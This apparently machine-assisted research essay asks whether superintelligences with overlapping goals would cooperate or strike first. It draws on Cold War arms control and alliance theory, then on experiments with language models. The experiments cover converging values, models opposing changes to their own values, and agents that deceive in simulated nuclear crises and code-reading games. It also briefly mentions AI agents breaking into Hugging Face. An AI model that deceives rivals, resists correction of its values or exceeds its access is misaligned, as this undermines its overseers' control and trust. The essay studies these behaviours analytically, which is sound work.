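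The border may also have mattered. Russia had gained territory from China by treaties that the Chinese considered unequal, and states can fight over land regardless of ideology. The split therefore shows only that a shared doctrine can fail to prevent conflict and that trust based on one can be misplaced, not that similar goals cause conflict. Mastny writes that Mao chose to end the alliance and that this puzzled the Soviets.

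In the same years, the Soviet Union was trying to coexist with the United States, whose ideology it rejected. Xia attributes this to nuclear weapons, which had led both countries' leaders to believe that an all-out confrontation would destroy them both. This fear of war helped Soviet relations with the United States more than a shared vision of the future helped the Soviet alliance with China.

### Which ideologies unite

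Walt (1987), in *The Origins of Alliances*, studied how states choose allies, using evidence mainly from the Middle East. He concluded that states usually ally against whoever threatens them, and that many alliances that look ideological are responses to a common threat. He also found that some ideologies make the states that share them more likely to compete than to form lasting alliances.

The ideologies that divide the states sharing them are those that call for a single movement under one leader. A king who believes in monarchy can leave other kings alone, because his title doesn't depend on their obedience. Pan-Arabists wanted all Arabs to form one nation, so every pan-Arab government was a possible ruler of the others. Egypt's president, Gamal Abdel Nasser, was as harsh with fellow Arab nationalists who defied him as with the monarchs he denounced. Communism was divisive for the same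 reason, since a world movement with one correct doctrine needs someone to decide what that doctrine is.

Two superintelligences that wanted the galaxy full of happy minds would be more like the kings if neither cared who created the minds, and more like the pan-Arabists if each thought only its own plan counted as the true version of the goal.

Walt's *Testing theories of alliance formation* (1988) says that the threat a state poses depends on its power, nearness, offensive capability and perceived intentions. In 1950 the United States produced about 40 per cent of the world's output and the Soviet Union 13.5 per cent, yet Western Europe allied with the United States. Soviet troops were closer, and Soviet intentions looked worse. Similarly, the most powerful superintelligence need not be the one that others fear most, if they have some way of judging its intentions.

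Walt may underrate ideology. In *Unity in Action*, Lebovic studied records of cooperation and conflict in the Middle East, including data from 1948 to 1978. He argues that the strength, duration and eventual end of Arab alignments against Israel point to a larger role for ideology than Walt allows.

Ideology can also stop states from allying when they need each other. Haas (2021), in *When Do Ideological Enemies Ally?*, attributes such cases partly to a government's vulnerability to ideological change at home. In the 1930s many British and French conservatives feared communism in their own countries and resisted an alliance with Moscow against Hitler. A superintelligence might similarly avoid a useful ally that could use contact to alter the superintelligence's goals or win over some of its copies.

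### The democratic peace

Democracies have a much better record than communist states. They have fought many wars but hardly ever against one another, a pattern called the democratic peace. The political scientist Jack Levy wrote in 1988 that this was the closest thing to an empirical law in the study of international relations. In 2021 Kosuke Imai and James Lo calculated that a hidden cause of peace could account for the pattern only if it were 47 times as common among pairs of democracies as among other pairs.

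Sceptics reply that both wars and democracies were rare for most of modern history, so chance could explain the lack of wars between democracies. If one pair of states in fifty consisted of two democracies, and fifty pairs went to war at random, the chance that none of them was a pair of democracies would be about 36 per cent. Henry Farber and Joanne Gowa reported in 1995 that before 1914 democracies were not significantly less likely to fight each other than other states were. The difference appeared after 1945, when most democracies feared the Soviet Union. A common enemy can't be the whole explanation, though, because established democracies have remained at peace with one another since the Soviet Union collapsed in 1991.

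Those who think democracy itself causes the peace among democracies disagree about how. Some say that democracies are used to settling disputes by compromise and expect the same of each other. Others say that leaders who answer to voters are slower to start wars likely to bring heavy losses, although this alone would not explain why democracies so often fight other kinds of state. A third explanation is that open politics helps rivals judge whether a government's threats are real. An opposition party has reason to expose a bluff, so a rival should take a threat seriously if even the opposition supports it.

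These explanations don't require democracies to have the same final goals. France and Germany have different goals, since each puts its own citizens first, but neither expects to fight the other. The democratic peace is therefore better evidence that shared rules and open decisions help prevent war than that shared goals do. If openness helps prevent war, superintelligences that could read each other's code might benefit from it even more than democracies do.

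### Agreements between enemies

The United States and the Soviet Union wanted opposite futures for the world, but from 1972 they limited their nuclear arsenals by treaty. Under the early treaties, each side checked the other's compliance itself, using satellites that could count missile silos, and promised not to interfere with the other's satellites. In 1983 American satellites detected a large radar near Krasnoyarsk, in Siberia, where a treaty on missile defences did not allow one. The Soviet government admitted the violation in 1989.

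In 1987 the United States and the Soviet Union signed a treaty abolishing all their ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. They destroyed 2,692 missiles while each other's inspectors watched, and each kept monitors at the gates of a missile plant in the other's country. By contrast, the 1972 convention banning biological weapons provided for no inspections. The Soviet Union signed it and secretly ran a huge biological weapons programme for years. The same government, with the same goals, could therefore be a much more reliable partner where cheating was easy to see than where it was not.

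The two countries remained rivals despite verification. They kept backing opposite sides in wars elsewhere, and Walt notes that the détente of the early 1970s broke down as each side accused the other of exploiting it. Fear of retaliation would probably have prevented a nuclear war for much of this time even without treaties, but inspection let the two countries limit an expensive competition without having to believe each other's promises.

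Trust came later. In a 2005 book, Andrew Kydd attributed its growth to costly signals, meaning gestures that an aggressor would be unwilling to make. The Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev accepted a missile treaty under which his country destroyed more than twice as many missiles as the United States. In December 1988 he announced that he would cut the armed forces by 500,000 troops and withdraw 5,000 tanks from Eastern Europe. A state planning to invade the West would have needed those tanks. He then pulled the last Soviet troops out of Afghanistan and let the communist governments of Eastern Europe fall.

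In the strike-or-wait model, a gesture has to be large enough to remove an agent's own reason to attack, but not so large that it gives its rival one. For example, an agent might rate its rival's world at 0.25 and be sure that the rival will wait. Striking gives the agent a 70 per cent chance of victory and is worth 0.675 to it, compared with 0.625 for peace. If it first scraps enough weapons to lower its chance of victory to 60 per cent, striking is worth only 0.60, so it prefers peace. A rival that rates the agent's world at 0.75 would still have no reason to attack, since attacking would be worth 0.85 to it and peace 0.875. If the agent scrapped three times as much, however, the rival would be certain to win and would gain by attacking.

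Kydd argued that most of the West's mistrust during the Cold War was justified because Soviet governments before Gorbachev's had not been trustworthy. Gorbachev's aims were different, and costly signals let Western leaders discover that Soviet goals had moved closer to their own. It is hard to say how much trust those signals would have created if the goals had stayed the same. Two superintelligences with fixed goals could use signals to show that their ambitions were already modest, but signaling would not make their ambitions modest.

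### Stable arrangements in nature and history

On the more optimistic view, powerful agents with conflicting goals mostly settle into mutualism, avoidance or indifference. The examples offered for this view come from nature as well as human societies. Gelada monkeys let Ethiopian wolves wander among their young, perhaps because the wolves keep other predators away, and the monkeys help the wolves find rodents. Criminal organisations often divide a market, because a victim that fights back makes each further step of a war more damaging to the attacker. People avoid jellyfish without trying to exterminate them, and they ignore most plankton.

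Greater intelligence might not change this pattern. It would make a rival easier to destroy, but also easier to avoid or trade with. People don't trade with ants largely because they can't communicate with them, but two superintelligences could communicate very well.

Hardly any of these examples involve a decisive first strike, which weakens them as evidence. Jellyfish will never be able to wipe out humanity, so people lose nothing by leaving them alone. If two gangs could each destroy the other at a stroke, dividing the market would be much less comfortable. They would be in a trust dilemma, where fear alone could start a war. The count of peaceful relationships also leaves out many that ended when one side destroyed the other, as Rome destroyed Carthage in 146 BC.

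Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) observe in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* that states have gone to war to stop a rival from gaining a decisive advantage. But they doubt that the United States or China would attack the other's AI programme merely as a precaution, since both have nuclear weapons and their leaders may regard superintelligence as science fiction. They consider an attack more likely if one side's AI were visibly and rapidly improving itself.

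The years from 1945 to 1949 partly support the optimists. The United States alone had nuclear weapons, knew that the Soviet Union would eventually build them, and did not attack. But it had few bombs at first and could not be sure of winning with few losses. A superintelligence with a short-lived lead might have both the means to win and the certainty of winning that the Americans lacked.

### From states to superintelligences

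Power usually shifts slowly between states because armies and factories take years to build, but an AI could copy itself onto new hardware in hours. Rendall and colleagues add that AI is much harder to count than planes or missiles, so rivals could disagree about who was stronger and each expect to win. An arms treaty between superintelligences would need something countable to inspect, such as computer chips or power stations, and better software could change how much a given number of them added to an AI's strength.

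On the other hand, copying could make a first strike less useful. Nuclear submarines deter an attack because an enemy can't be sure of finding them all, and hidden copies of an AI could do the same if they kept weapons to retaliate with. In the strike-or-wait model, this would reduce the first-strike advantage, *d*, and so the temptation to strike. Hidden copies would also make disarmament harder to verify.

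Inspectors at a missile plant could count what left the plant but couldn't tell what Gorbachev intended. Reading a superintelligence's code might also reveal its intentions, and Rendall and colleagues suggest that advanced AI could help states monitor agreements and bind themselves to promises. The record supports relying on such openness only indirectly, because no state has ever opened its decision-making so completely to a rival. Openness would also not always bring peace. If Soviet leaders could have read Mao's intentions in 1950, they might have refused the alliance and treated him as a rival from the start.

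Faster thinking could make war between superintelligences more or less likely. Rendall and colleagues fear that automated warfare would leave human leaders too little time to decide in a crisis. If a missile took half an hour to arrive, two superintelligences might cope better than human leaders because they could negotiate at length before it landed, but an attack on their computers might leave them no time at all. Superintelligences could also reassure each other faster. Gorbachev's concessions took years, while they could exchange many small ones in minutes if these only required changes to software. Dismantling a weapon would still be limited by the speed of the machinery.

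The largest difference is that a superintelligence's victory could be permanent. Germany and Japan lost the Second World War completely, yet within a generation they were prosperous allies of their main Western enemies. Human conquerors die, and their empires break up. A superintelligence might keep what it won for as long as stars could power it, so an agent that waited and lost might never recover. James Fearon doubts that even a superintelligence could overcome every countermeasure that protects a nuclear deterrent, and other analysts expect espionage to make any lead brief. Rendall and colleagues reply that states might be quick to attack in a crisis even if their fear of a first strike was unfounded.

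They also regard it as almost certain that nuclear deterrence will eventually fail, though it has worked so far. If the risk of war is 1 per cent a year, the chance of peace is 37 per cent over a century but only about one in 23,000 over a thousand years. Two superintelligences with plans for billions of years would therefore need much more than the kind of balance that prevented war between the superpowers during the Cold War. The yearly risk would have to keep falling, which might give them a reason to accept inspections, or even a merger, that no government has ever accepted.

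## Experiments on whether AI models come to share values

Researchers can ask language models to choose between thousands of pairs of possible worlds, repeat the questions as often as they like, and compare the models' answers, which historians can't do with Mao and Khrushchev. The results bear on the first link, whether agents that know much the same facts end up with the same final goals.

### Choices between possible worlds

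In *Utility Engineering* (2025), Mazeika, Yin and colleagues asked 23 language models about 500 possible outcomes, including receiving a kayak, a 10 per cent fall in global poverty and an asteroid strike that devastates the Earth. They presented two outcomes at a time and asked which the model would prefer, allowing only "A" or "B" as an answer. Because the order of the options can affect the answer, they asked each question in both orders and combined the results.

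They then looked for a utility function that would reproduce each model's choices. The function gives each outcome an average score and a variance, because a model doesn't always answer the same way. The larger the gap between two averages, relative to the variances, the more often the model should pick the outcome with the higher average. For example, if the averages differ by 1 and each variance is 0.5, the model should pick that outcome 84 per cent of the time.

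Utility functions fitted the preferences of larger models better, and larger models came closer to valuing gambles at their expected utility. Circular preferences, like those of Omohundro's traveller, were also rarer in larger models. In the largest, fewer than 1 per cent of sampled triples of outcomes formed a circle.

Two agents can both be coherent and still disagree, for example if one loves kayaks and the other hates them. To test for agreement, Mazeika and colleagues compared the models' lists of scores using cosine similarity, which is 1 when two lists are proportional and 0 when they are unrelated. The lists were more similar among models that did better on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, and this held across different classes of model.

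Models also lean the same way on real-life dilemmas. In *Growth First, Care Second?*, Chen, Choi and colleagues (2026) took 5,728 dilemmas, such as whether to move to a city or stay in a small town, from four Reddit advice forums. They asked three models from different developers (GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp and Gemini-2.5-Flash) to choose between the two options in each. All three favoured exploration and growth over benevolence and connection.

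### What a similarity score can hide

Some of the rise in similarity that Mazeika and colleagues found could have occurred because larger models answer more consistently, rather than because their values are closer. If two models had the same underlying preferences, but half of the variation in each one's measured scores was random noise, the correlation between their scores would be about 0.5. If the noise fell to a tenth of the variation, the correlation would rise to about 0.9 without any change in either model's preferences. Larger models do answer more consistently, so this effect could be substantial.

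Very different agents would also rank many of the outcomes alike. The superintelligence that wants as many happy minds as possible and the one that wants happy minds to last would both welcome a fall in poverty and dread an asteroid strike. Their similarity could be close to 1 even if their goal overlap, *v*, was low.

Other outcomes concern the model itself, such as "You receive $500,000." If two models both score such an outcome highly, each wants it for itself, which could make them rivals. Mazeika and colleagues found that GPT-4o valued its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American, and that larger models were more opposed to future changes in their own values. More reassuringly, larger models tended to dislike outcomes that gave them coercive power.

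*Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025) shows how easily a language model's preference for itself can shift to another model. In one test, researchers told Mistral Large 3 either that it was Mistral or that it was DeepSeek, and this changed how strongly it favoured Mistral over DeepSeek. They found the same effect in three other models.

### Survey answers from 106 models

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Have Values?*, gave 106 models 242 questions from the World Values Survey, which covers views on religion, politics, economics and society. They placed each question in 625 imagined situations, which varied factors such as economic pressure and social hierarchy, so each model answered about 150,000 queries. They converted the answers into scores for ten basic values, including power, tradition and benevolence, and did the same with the answers of about 95,000 human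 respondents.

Zhang and colleagues report that capable models settle into a tight, idealised profile of values outside the normal human range, a pattern they call "value crystallization". Most models differed more from the country most similar to them than any two countries differed from each other. The researchers also sorted the human respondents into five types. Most of the leading closed models, those available only through a company's service, were closest to the rarest type, which makes up about 10.5 per cent of respondents and scores high on stimulation, power and self-direction.

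A tight profile means that one model's answers vary little, so two models can each have a tight profile and still hold different values. It is also doubtful that the closed models' profiles are tight, because their spread averaged 0.159, compared with 0.110 for a group of mostly smaller models that anyone can download. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.6, among the newest models in the comparison, had the widest spreads, at 0.453 and 0.480.

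The models' profiles also differed in content. Gemini 2.5 Pro was 1.505 away from the human average and the Chinese model Doubao 1.5 was 0.536 away, so the two were at least 0.969 apart. The average distance between humans was 0.527. Nine of the twelve closed models were closest to the same human type, but OpenAI developed six of those nine.

Profiles also differed between successive releases within a model family, even though answers became more concentrated from GPT-2 to GPT-5 and in the Qwen and Llama families. Zhang and colleagues conclude that each round of training moves the profile again. If better models were all approaching one correct set of values, every family should converge on the same profile. Their survey was designed for humans and their prompts were mostly in English, so the study could have missed both differences and similarities that matter only to machines.

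### Models that rewrite their own instructions

Mazeika's and Zhang's teams studied models as their developers had left them. Stroganov (2026), in *When LLMs Modify Themselves*, let six models change their own system prompts, the standing instructions that a model reads before a conversation, but not their underlying networks. The models were Claude Opus 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-4o, GPT-5.1, Grok-4 and Gemini-3 Pro. Each started with an empty prompt, drafted a new one and tried it out in test conversations. It could then adopt the draft and repeat the process, or declare that it had finished.

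Stroganov ran each model three times under each of three conditions, for a total of 54 runs. The model had no assigned goal in the first condition, had to make itself happier in the second, and had to make itself better in whatever sense it chose in the third.

Three values, clarity, curiosity and honesty, appeared in at least five of every model's nine runs. Helpfulness narrowly missed, because GPT-4o included it in only four. Four models also had values that they stated markedly more often than the others did:

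- **Claude Opus 4.5:** humility about what it knows.
- **GPT-4o:** care, collaboration and growth.
- **GPT-5.1:** the user's autonomy, and craft.
- **Grok-4:** playfulness and safety.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini-3 Pro had no distinctive values. The agreement on honesty depends partly on how Stroganov sorted the models' words. GPT-4o rarely used the word "honest", so he counted its references to accuracy and transparency as honesty.

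The shared values of clarity, curiosity and honesty were already in the first versions of the models' instructions. If reflection had drawn the models together, these values should have emerged gradually as the models revised the instructions. Later versions mostly added practical values such as adaptability or replaced old terms with new ones. At the end, two prompts by the same model shared on average 59 per cent of their combined value terms, compared with 48 per cent for prompts by different models.

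Stroganov also asked five of the models about their values without any rewriting. Each model's final prompts were closer to its own answers than to any other model's, which suggests that the models mostly wrote down values they already had. The experiment had only three runs per condition, so it can't detect small effects. Rewriting a page of instructions is also a very limited kind of reflection compared with what a superintelligence could do.

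### Common origin or common reasoning

The similarities could arise because more capable models reason better about the same world, as philosophers who expect moral convergence would predict, or because developers build their models in similar ways. Mazeika and colleagues suspect that overlapping training text is a driving factor. *When Your AI Agent Succumbs to Peer-Pressure* (2025) adds shared tuning methods and the use of text written by other models as likely sources. Tuning often relies on human raters, who reward answers they like. If raters at every company reward honesty and curiosity, every company's model will learn to profess them.

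The rise in similarity with capability doesn't show which explanation is correct. More capable models have usually learned more from the same human writing, so both explanations predict that they will be more alike.

Some results suggest that training matters a lot. Zhang and colleagues compared models before and after tuning and found that tuning made answers more concentrated but moved model families in different directions. Qwen moved almost straight towards the human average, while early Llama models moved in quite another direction. Mazeika and colleagues trained a small Llama model on the preferences of a simulated citizens' assembly, without teaching it new facts about the world, and its agreement with the assembly rose from 73.2 to 90.6 per cent.

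Zhang and colleagues also had models write out their reasoning before answering. On average, this changed the score for each of the ten values by no more than 0.056. Scores moved towards the human average in tuned models, but less consistently in one direction in untuned models. This counts slightly against the idea that reasoning alone leads to shared values, though a short passage of reasoning is a weak test of what long reflection might do.

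To separate the two explanations, researchers would have to train models that have different origins but learn about the same world. They could train several model families from scratch on text from societies with different values, exclude text written by other models, and use raters who reward different things. Every family would learn the same science and include both small and large models.

In a hypothetical example, similarity among ordinary models might rise from 0.5 for small models to 0.8 for large ones. If reasoning causes the rise, the separate families should also grow more alike as they become more capable, whereas if common origin causes it, similarity should rise within each family but stay low between them. The researchers would also have to test beliefs separately from values, because two models may choose the same policy only because both have learned that it works. Since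 all human writing comes from one species, the strictest version of the experiment would include agents that had learned without human writing.

In a cheaper experiment, researchers could train one copy of a model to prefer a world with many minds and another copy to prefer a world where minds last, check that the two still agreed on the facts, and give both a long time to think. If the copies' values moved closer together, and the effect was stronger in more capable models, that would support the idea that reasoning makes values converge. But if both copies returned to the original model's view, the training might just have worn off.

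Real superintelligences could still have similar goals because of a common origin, even if reasoning did nothing to bring their goals together. But this similarity would be fragile. Two governments could each train a system to put its own country first, and the systems would share a self-referring goal while favoring different countries.

### From stated values to conduct

A model can learn what an assistant is supposed to say about its values without those values guiding what it does. Mazeika and colleagues found some connection between models' preferences and their answers to open-ended questions, such as which painting from a museum they would save from a fire. The largest models named the option they had scored highest more than 60 per cent of the time. But the questions were hypothetical, and the models gave up nothing by choosing one option over another.

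*When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) describes a more demanding test, which compared the work models produced when an outcome they rated highly was at stake with their work when the outcome was one they rated low. Judges who didn't know which outcome was at stake found no clear difference in quality, and more than half of the 8,400 comparisons were ties. In most cases the models had rated the two outcomes far apart, so similar ratings are unlikely to explain the result. The models may have done their best every time, or they may not have treated the outcomes as real.

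Stated preferences can also depend on the setting. When Mazeika and colleagues tested GPT-4o, its answers implied that it would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life. But *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (2026) reports that models rank countries differently depending on the deployment context. An agent that learned a rival's preferences in one setting might therefore predict its behavior poorly in another.

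In Stroganov's experiment, models with the same three core values behaved very differently. The two Claude models declared they had finished in all 18 of their runs, while GPT-4o did so in one of nine. Stroganov let one GPT-4o run continue to 101 versions, and it kept the shared vocabulary throughout. He then had GPT-4o compare answers from before and after 20 of its revisions to the instructions, without knowing which was which. It couldn't reliably pick the better answer in any of the 20 comparisons.

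No model in Stroganov's 54 runs adopted deception or power-seeking as a value. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face were not part of his study, so their conduct doesn't contradict this result. But it shows why a rival might want better evidence than a list of admirable values.

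## Experiments in which AI models face one another

One way to get better evidence is to watch a model compete against another that can exploit its mistakes. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) put the language models GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash in charge of rival nuclear states in a simulated crisis.

### A simulated nuclear crisis

Each pair of models played six games, and each model also played one game against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. One state had better technology and 1,944 nuclear warheads, while the other had a much larger army and 347 warheads. On every turn, each model assessed the situation, predicted its rival's next move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. Both sides acted at the same time.

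The models had 30 actions to choose from, ranging from complete surrender through sanctions and conventional war to a nuclear attack on the rival's capital and cities. Payne gave each action a number between −95 and 1,000, which the models couldn't see. The side whose action had the higher number gained territory, and a side with a large enough lead won the game. Nuclear-level actions had a 5 to 15 per cent risk of an accident that made them one to three steps more extreme. Only the side that had the accident knew that the escalation was accidental.

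| | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 3 Flash | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Games in which it reached the level of a limited nuclear strike | 86% | 79% | 64% |
| Games in which it reached the level of a threat to destroy cities | 64% | 29% | 36% |
| Games in which it reached all-out nuclear war | 0% | 7% | 14% |
| Turns on which its action was close to its announcement | 71.7% | 50.0% | 75.3% |
| Turns on which its action was clearly harsher | 17.8% | 24.2% | 9.9% |
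| Turns on which its action was clearly milder | 10.5% | 25.8% | 14.8% |

At least one side reached the level of a limited nuclear strike in 95 per cent of the games. This figure may overstate how often the models used nuclear weapons, because two of the actions ranked above a limited strike are only threats. GPT-5.2 reached all-out war twice, both times because an accident escalated a less extreme action it had chosen. Only Gemini chose all-out war deliberately, and it did so once.

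Payne counts gaps between announcements and actions as deception. Claude's gaps were the most systematic. At low levels of escalation its actions matched its announcements 84 per cent of the time, but at middle levels it went further than it had announced 70 per cent of the time. Payne describes announcements as a way to communicate before acting, but in his most detailed account of a turn, a rival saw an announcement only after both sides had acted. If that account is right, a false announcement could mislead a rival only about later moves, and the two sides couldn't use announcements to agree on restraint for the current turn.

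No model chose any of the eight actions that gave something up, from a symbolic concession to surrender. The mildest action any of them took, returning all forces to where they had been before the crisis, made up about 7 per cent of choices. Payne counted 285 threats of the form "if you do this, I will do that", and the rival became less aggressive on the next turn after only 27 per cent of them.

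Payne finds the lack of concessions puzzling. He suggests that training may make it easier for models to learn to escalate than to give in, or that they treat any concession as ruinous to their reputation. A simpler explanation is that the rules discouraged concessions. A side that made one lost territory unless its rival conceded at least as much, and a game could not end in a settlement. One side's territorial gain was always the other's loss, so the two sides had nothing to bargain over except avoiding mutual destruction. The game therefore leaves out most of the deals that matter to Fearon's puzzle, which is why rational agents fight when both would prefer some deal.

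### Credibility and restraint

Payne reports that high mutual credibility made conflict come faster instead of deterring it. His evidence is the three games in which a model played against its own copy:

- **Claude**, which its copy found highly credible, reached the nuclear level on turn 4, and the game ended on turn 7.
- **GPT-5.2**, also highly credible to its copy, reached the nuclear level on turn 6, but neither side went beyond nuclear warnings in 40 turns.
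- **Gemini**, which had low credibility, reached the nuclear level on turn 1, and the game ended on turn 9.

Claude's game shows that two sides can believe each other's threats and still escalate quickly. But the pair with low credibility reached the nuclear level soonest, and one of the two highly credible pairs had the calmest of the three games. The pairs also played different scenarios, so three games are too few to separate the effect of credibility from those of the model and the scenario.

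There is better evidence that a reputation for restraint can invite attack. In games without a deadline, GPT-5.2 usually announced restraint and then showed it, and it lost all four of these games against other models. Its rivals believed it and concluded that they could safely escalate. The strike-or-wait model predicts this when goals overlap little, because an agent then does better by striking if it is sure its rival will wait.

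GPT-5.2 reached the level of a limited nuclear strike in every game with a deadline, compared with 17 per cent of games without one, and it won six of the eight games with a deadline. In one game it spent 18 turns building a reputation for restraint, and Gemini predicted a conventional attack just before GPT-5.2 launched a nuclear one. A rational player has less reason to hold back near a deadline, because its rival will soon have no chance to retaliate or return a favour. But the games with deadlines also had more desperate scenarios, and Payne acknowledges that he can't fully separate the two effects.

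### Assigned roles and the models' own goals

The models may have been aggressive because Payne's instructions asked them to play aggressive parts. In every game, he told one side that it was the aggressor. In one scenario he warned that the side that hesitated faced "total annihilation", and in another that backing down would cause allies to defect. Some of the models' explanations drew directly on this material. When Claude threatened to destroy cities in one game, it cited its role as aggressor and the scenario's statement that the opportunity might not come again. Payne describes Gemini as a "madman" that cultivated a reputation for unpredictability, but several of the remarks he quotes repeat his profile of the leader it was playing, whom he had described as unpredictable and "intuitive with bravado".

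Payne replies that a familiar setting lets models use what they know about strategy. He also points out that each model played both states and kept its own style, and that the same instructions led to very different games. In a scenario about a leader's credibility with allies, Claude and Gemini escalated to threats against cities in a 16-turn game, while two copies of GPT-5.2 never went beyond warnings in their 40-turn game.

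These comparisons show that the models' training mattered as well as their roles. They don't show what the models would have done without roles, because every game assigned them. To find out, researchers could keep the rules but remove the leaders' personalities and the warnings about weakness, or let the two sides sign a treaty that gave both a better score than fighting. If models still refused every concession, their refusals would be harder to attribute to the game's setup.

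Earlier research suggests that behaviour depends on both the setting and the model. Payne cites a 2024 study in which Max Lamparth and colleagues found that language models were more aggressive than human experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China, and very sensitive to how the researchers framed it. In 2025 Payne and Baptiste Alloui-Cros analysed nearly 32,000 decisions by an earlier generation of models in repeated prisoner's dilemmas. Gemini was ruthless, OpenAI's models cooperated even when it hurt them badly, and Claude was flexible. Some of these differences reappeared in the nuclear game, although its instructions were completely different. Newer versions have since replaced the three models that played the nuclear game, and Payne warned that the newer ones might behave differently.

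### Mechanisms that make cooperation pay

Simpler games can test whether models cooperate when both sides could gain from it. Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CoopEval*, tested six models in four games:

- a prisoner's dilemma;
- a public goods game, in which players can profit from others' contributions without contributing;
- a pricing game, in which each player gains by slightly undercutting the other;
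- a trust game, in which one player can invest with another, who may keep the returns.

The models were Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, a small Qwen model and two versions of Gemini 3 Flash, one with step-by-step reasoning and one without. Each model had instructions to maximise its own points.

When the models played once without help, the newer ones nearly always defected. Only GPT-4o, the oldest model, cooperated about half the time, except in the public goods game, where it contributed about 20 per cent of the time. Earlier studies had found that models with stronger reasoning cooperate less. Later work sometimes credits this finding to Tewolde and colleagues, but they found that recent models defect whether or not they reason step by step.

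The models' defection is little evidence of their own goals. In the prisoner's dilemma that Tewolde and colleagues used, a player who cooperates gives up 1 point and gives its partner 2. A player that cares only about its own points should therefore defect whatever it expects its partner to do, so distrust plays no part in the choice. A player that valued its partner's points more than half as much as its own should always cooperate. The models were instructed to care only about their own points, so defecting shows that they understood the game and followed their instructions.

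Tewolde and colleagues then added mechanisms that can make cooperation worthwhile even for a selfish player:

- **Repetition.** The same partners keep playing, with an 80 per cent chance of another round each time, and can see what happened in the last three rounds.
- **Reputation.** Each player meets a new partner every round and sees that partner's recent history. In a fuller version, it also sees the histories of the partner's earlier partners.
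- **Mediator.** A player can let a third party choose for it. For example, the mediator might cooperate on behalf of both players if both delegate, but defect on behalf of a player who delegates alone.
- **Contracts.** Players can agree on payments that depend on what each does. If a lone defector had to pay its partner 2 points, it would end up with 1 point instead of 3, and it would do better to cooperate and get 2.

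The models wrote their own proposals for mediators and contracts, then voted on which to use. The table gives the average payoff across the four games, not the percentage of cooperative choices. On its scale, 0 is what players get if everyone defects and 1 is what they get if everyone cooperates.

| Mechanism | All six models equally common | After selection |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.07 | 0.02 |
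| Reputation, fuller version | 0.23 | not calculated |
| Reputation | 0.32 | not calculated |
| Repetition | 0.59 | 0.99 |
| Mediator | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Contracts | 0.80 | 1.00 |

The last column comes from a simulation in which users gradually switch to whichever models earn the most. Without a mechanism, this selection drove out the more cooperative models. When the game included repetition, mediators or contracts, selection instead removed the models that handled the mechanism badly, and players reached cooperative outcomes 90 to 100 per cent of the time. Competition among equally selfish agents can therefore spread either defection or cooperation, depending on the rules.

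Tewolde and colleagues prove that repetition, mediators, contracts and the fuller version of reputation can all support full cooperation among rational players. The models used some of these mechanisms much more easily than others and had the most trouble with reputation. They cooperated less with a partner that had cooperated in the previous round than with one that had no history. When a partner had defected in the previous round, they defected 80 to 100 per cent of the time. In 58 per cent of their explanations under reputation, the models mentioned uncertainty about the other players' intentions or strategies, far more often than under the other mechanisms. Reputation also worked better when further rounds were less likely, although theory predicts the opposite. The poor results may therefore come more from trouble using a partner's history than from calculated distrust, and a superintelligence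 would presumably use that history better.

Contracts and mediators worked well partly because the game's software enforced them. Two superintelligences with no authority above them would have to build something equally reliable themselves. Repeated play can sustain cooperation without an enforcer, but only if both players survive. With the payoffs of this prisoner's dilemma, the threat of defecting forever is enough to keep a selfish player cooperating if the chance of another round is at least one half. If one defection destroyed the other player, that player could not carry out the threat.

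### Models that read each other's strategies

Tennenholtz and others showed in theory that programs can cooperate by reading each other's code, even when they meet only once. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, studied whether language models can read and write such programs.

The researchers first gave models the code of 239 strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma. The models had to predict whether each strategy would cooperate for ten rounds with a partner that always cooperated. The best model, o4-mini, was right 88 per cent of the time when the researchers removed comments and descriptive class names, and 84 per cent when they replaced every name in the code with a meaningless string. Random guessing would be right about 50 per cent of the time. The models therefore relied mainly on how the code worked rather than on helpful labels. They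 made more mistakes with programs that involved chance.

Reading strategies this accurately could reassure some rivals, just as an imperfect inspection can. But the strategies in the test came from a research library, and a rival planning an attack would try much harder to look peaceful.

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner also had the model Kimi K2 write programs to play against each other. Each contest had ten stages, and before each stage an agent could study its opponent's previous program and rewrite its own. The researchers told some agents only to maximise their score, others to do so without deceiving or exploiting anyone, and others to deceive when it helped. The agents played the repeated prisoner's dilemma and a game in which two players collect coins on a grid. In the coin game, a player gains a point for each coin it takes, but if the coin is the other player's colour, the other player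 loses two points.

The deceptive agents tried to exploit their opponents most often and were the only ones to use feints, but they did not do substantially better than their opponents in either game. The agents told to avoid deception often wrote defences into their programs and were the main ones to copy what an opponent did. Being able to read each other's programs therefore didn't stop agents from trying to deceive each other, but it seems to have limited what they gained. Because the agents could rewrite their programs between stages, an opponent who had read one program couldn't be certain what the next would do. Two superintelligences that could read each other's programs would have the same problem unless they could also prove that they wouldn't change.

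In *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* (Glass, 2026), each strategy is a short document in ordinary English rather than computer code. One player, the dictator, either splits 60 units equally with another player or keeps them all, and this choice can depend on the other player's document. Glass ran a tournament of nine such strategies and had Claude Opus 4.6 work out what each would do as dictator when paired with each of the nine, including itself. Two other models agreed with its decisions in 79 and 78 of the 81 cases. Claude was applying the rules it was given, so the results don't show whether it would choose to cooperate.

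The winning strategy, Mirror, shares only with players that would share with it. A strategy that always shares came eighth, and one that always takes came last, because every strategy except the one that always shares takes from it. These results depend on diminishing returns. Glass assumes that 30 units are worth about 84 per cent as much to a player as 60. If 30 units were worth less than half as much as 60, selfish strategies would take over most of the population in his model. If value rose in proportion to the amount, sharing would add nothing to the total, as Tomasik found for two agents that each want to turn as much matter as possible into their own kind of paperclip.

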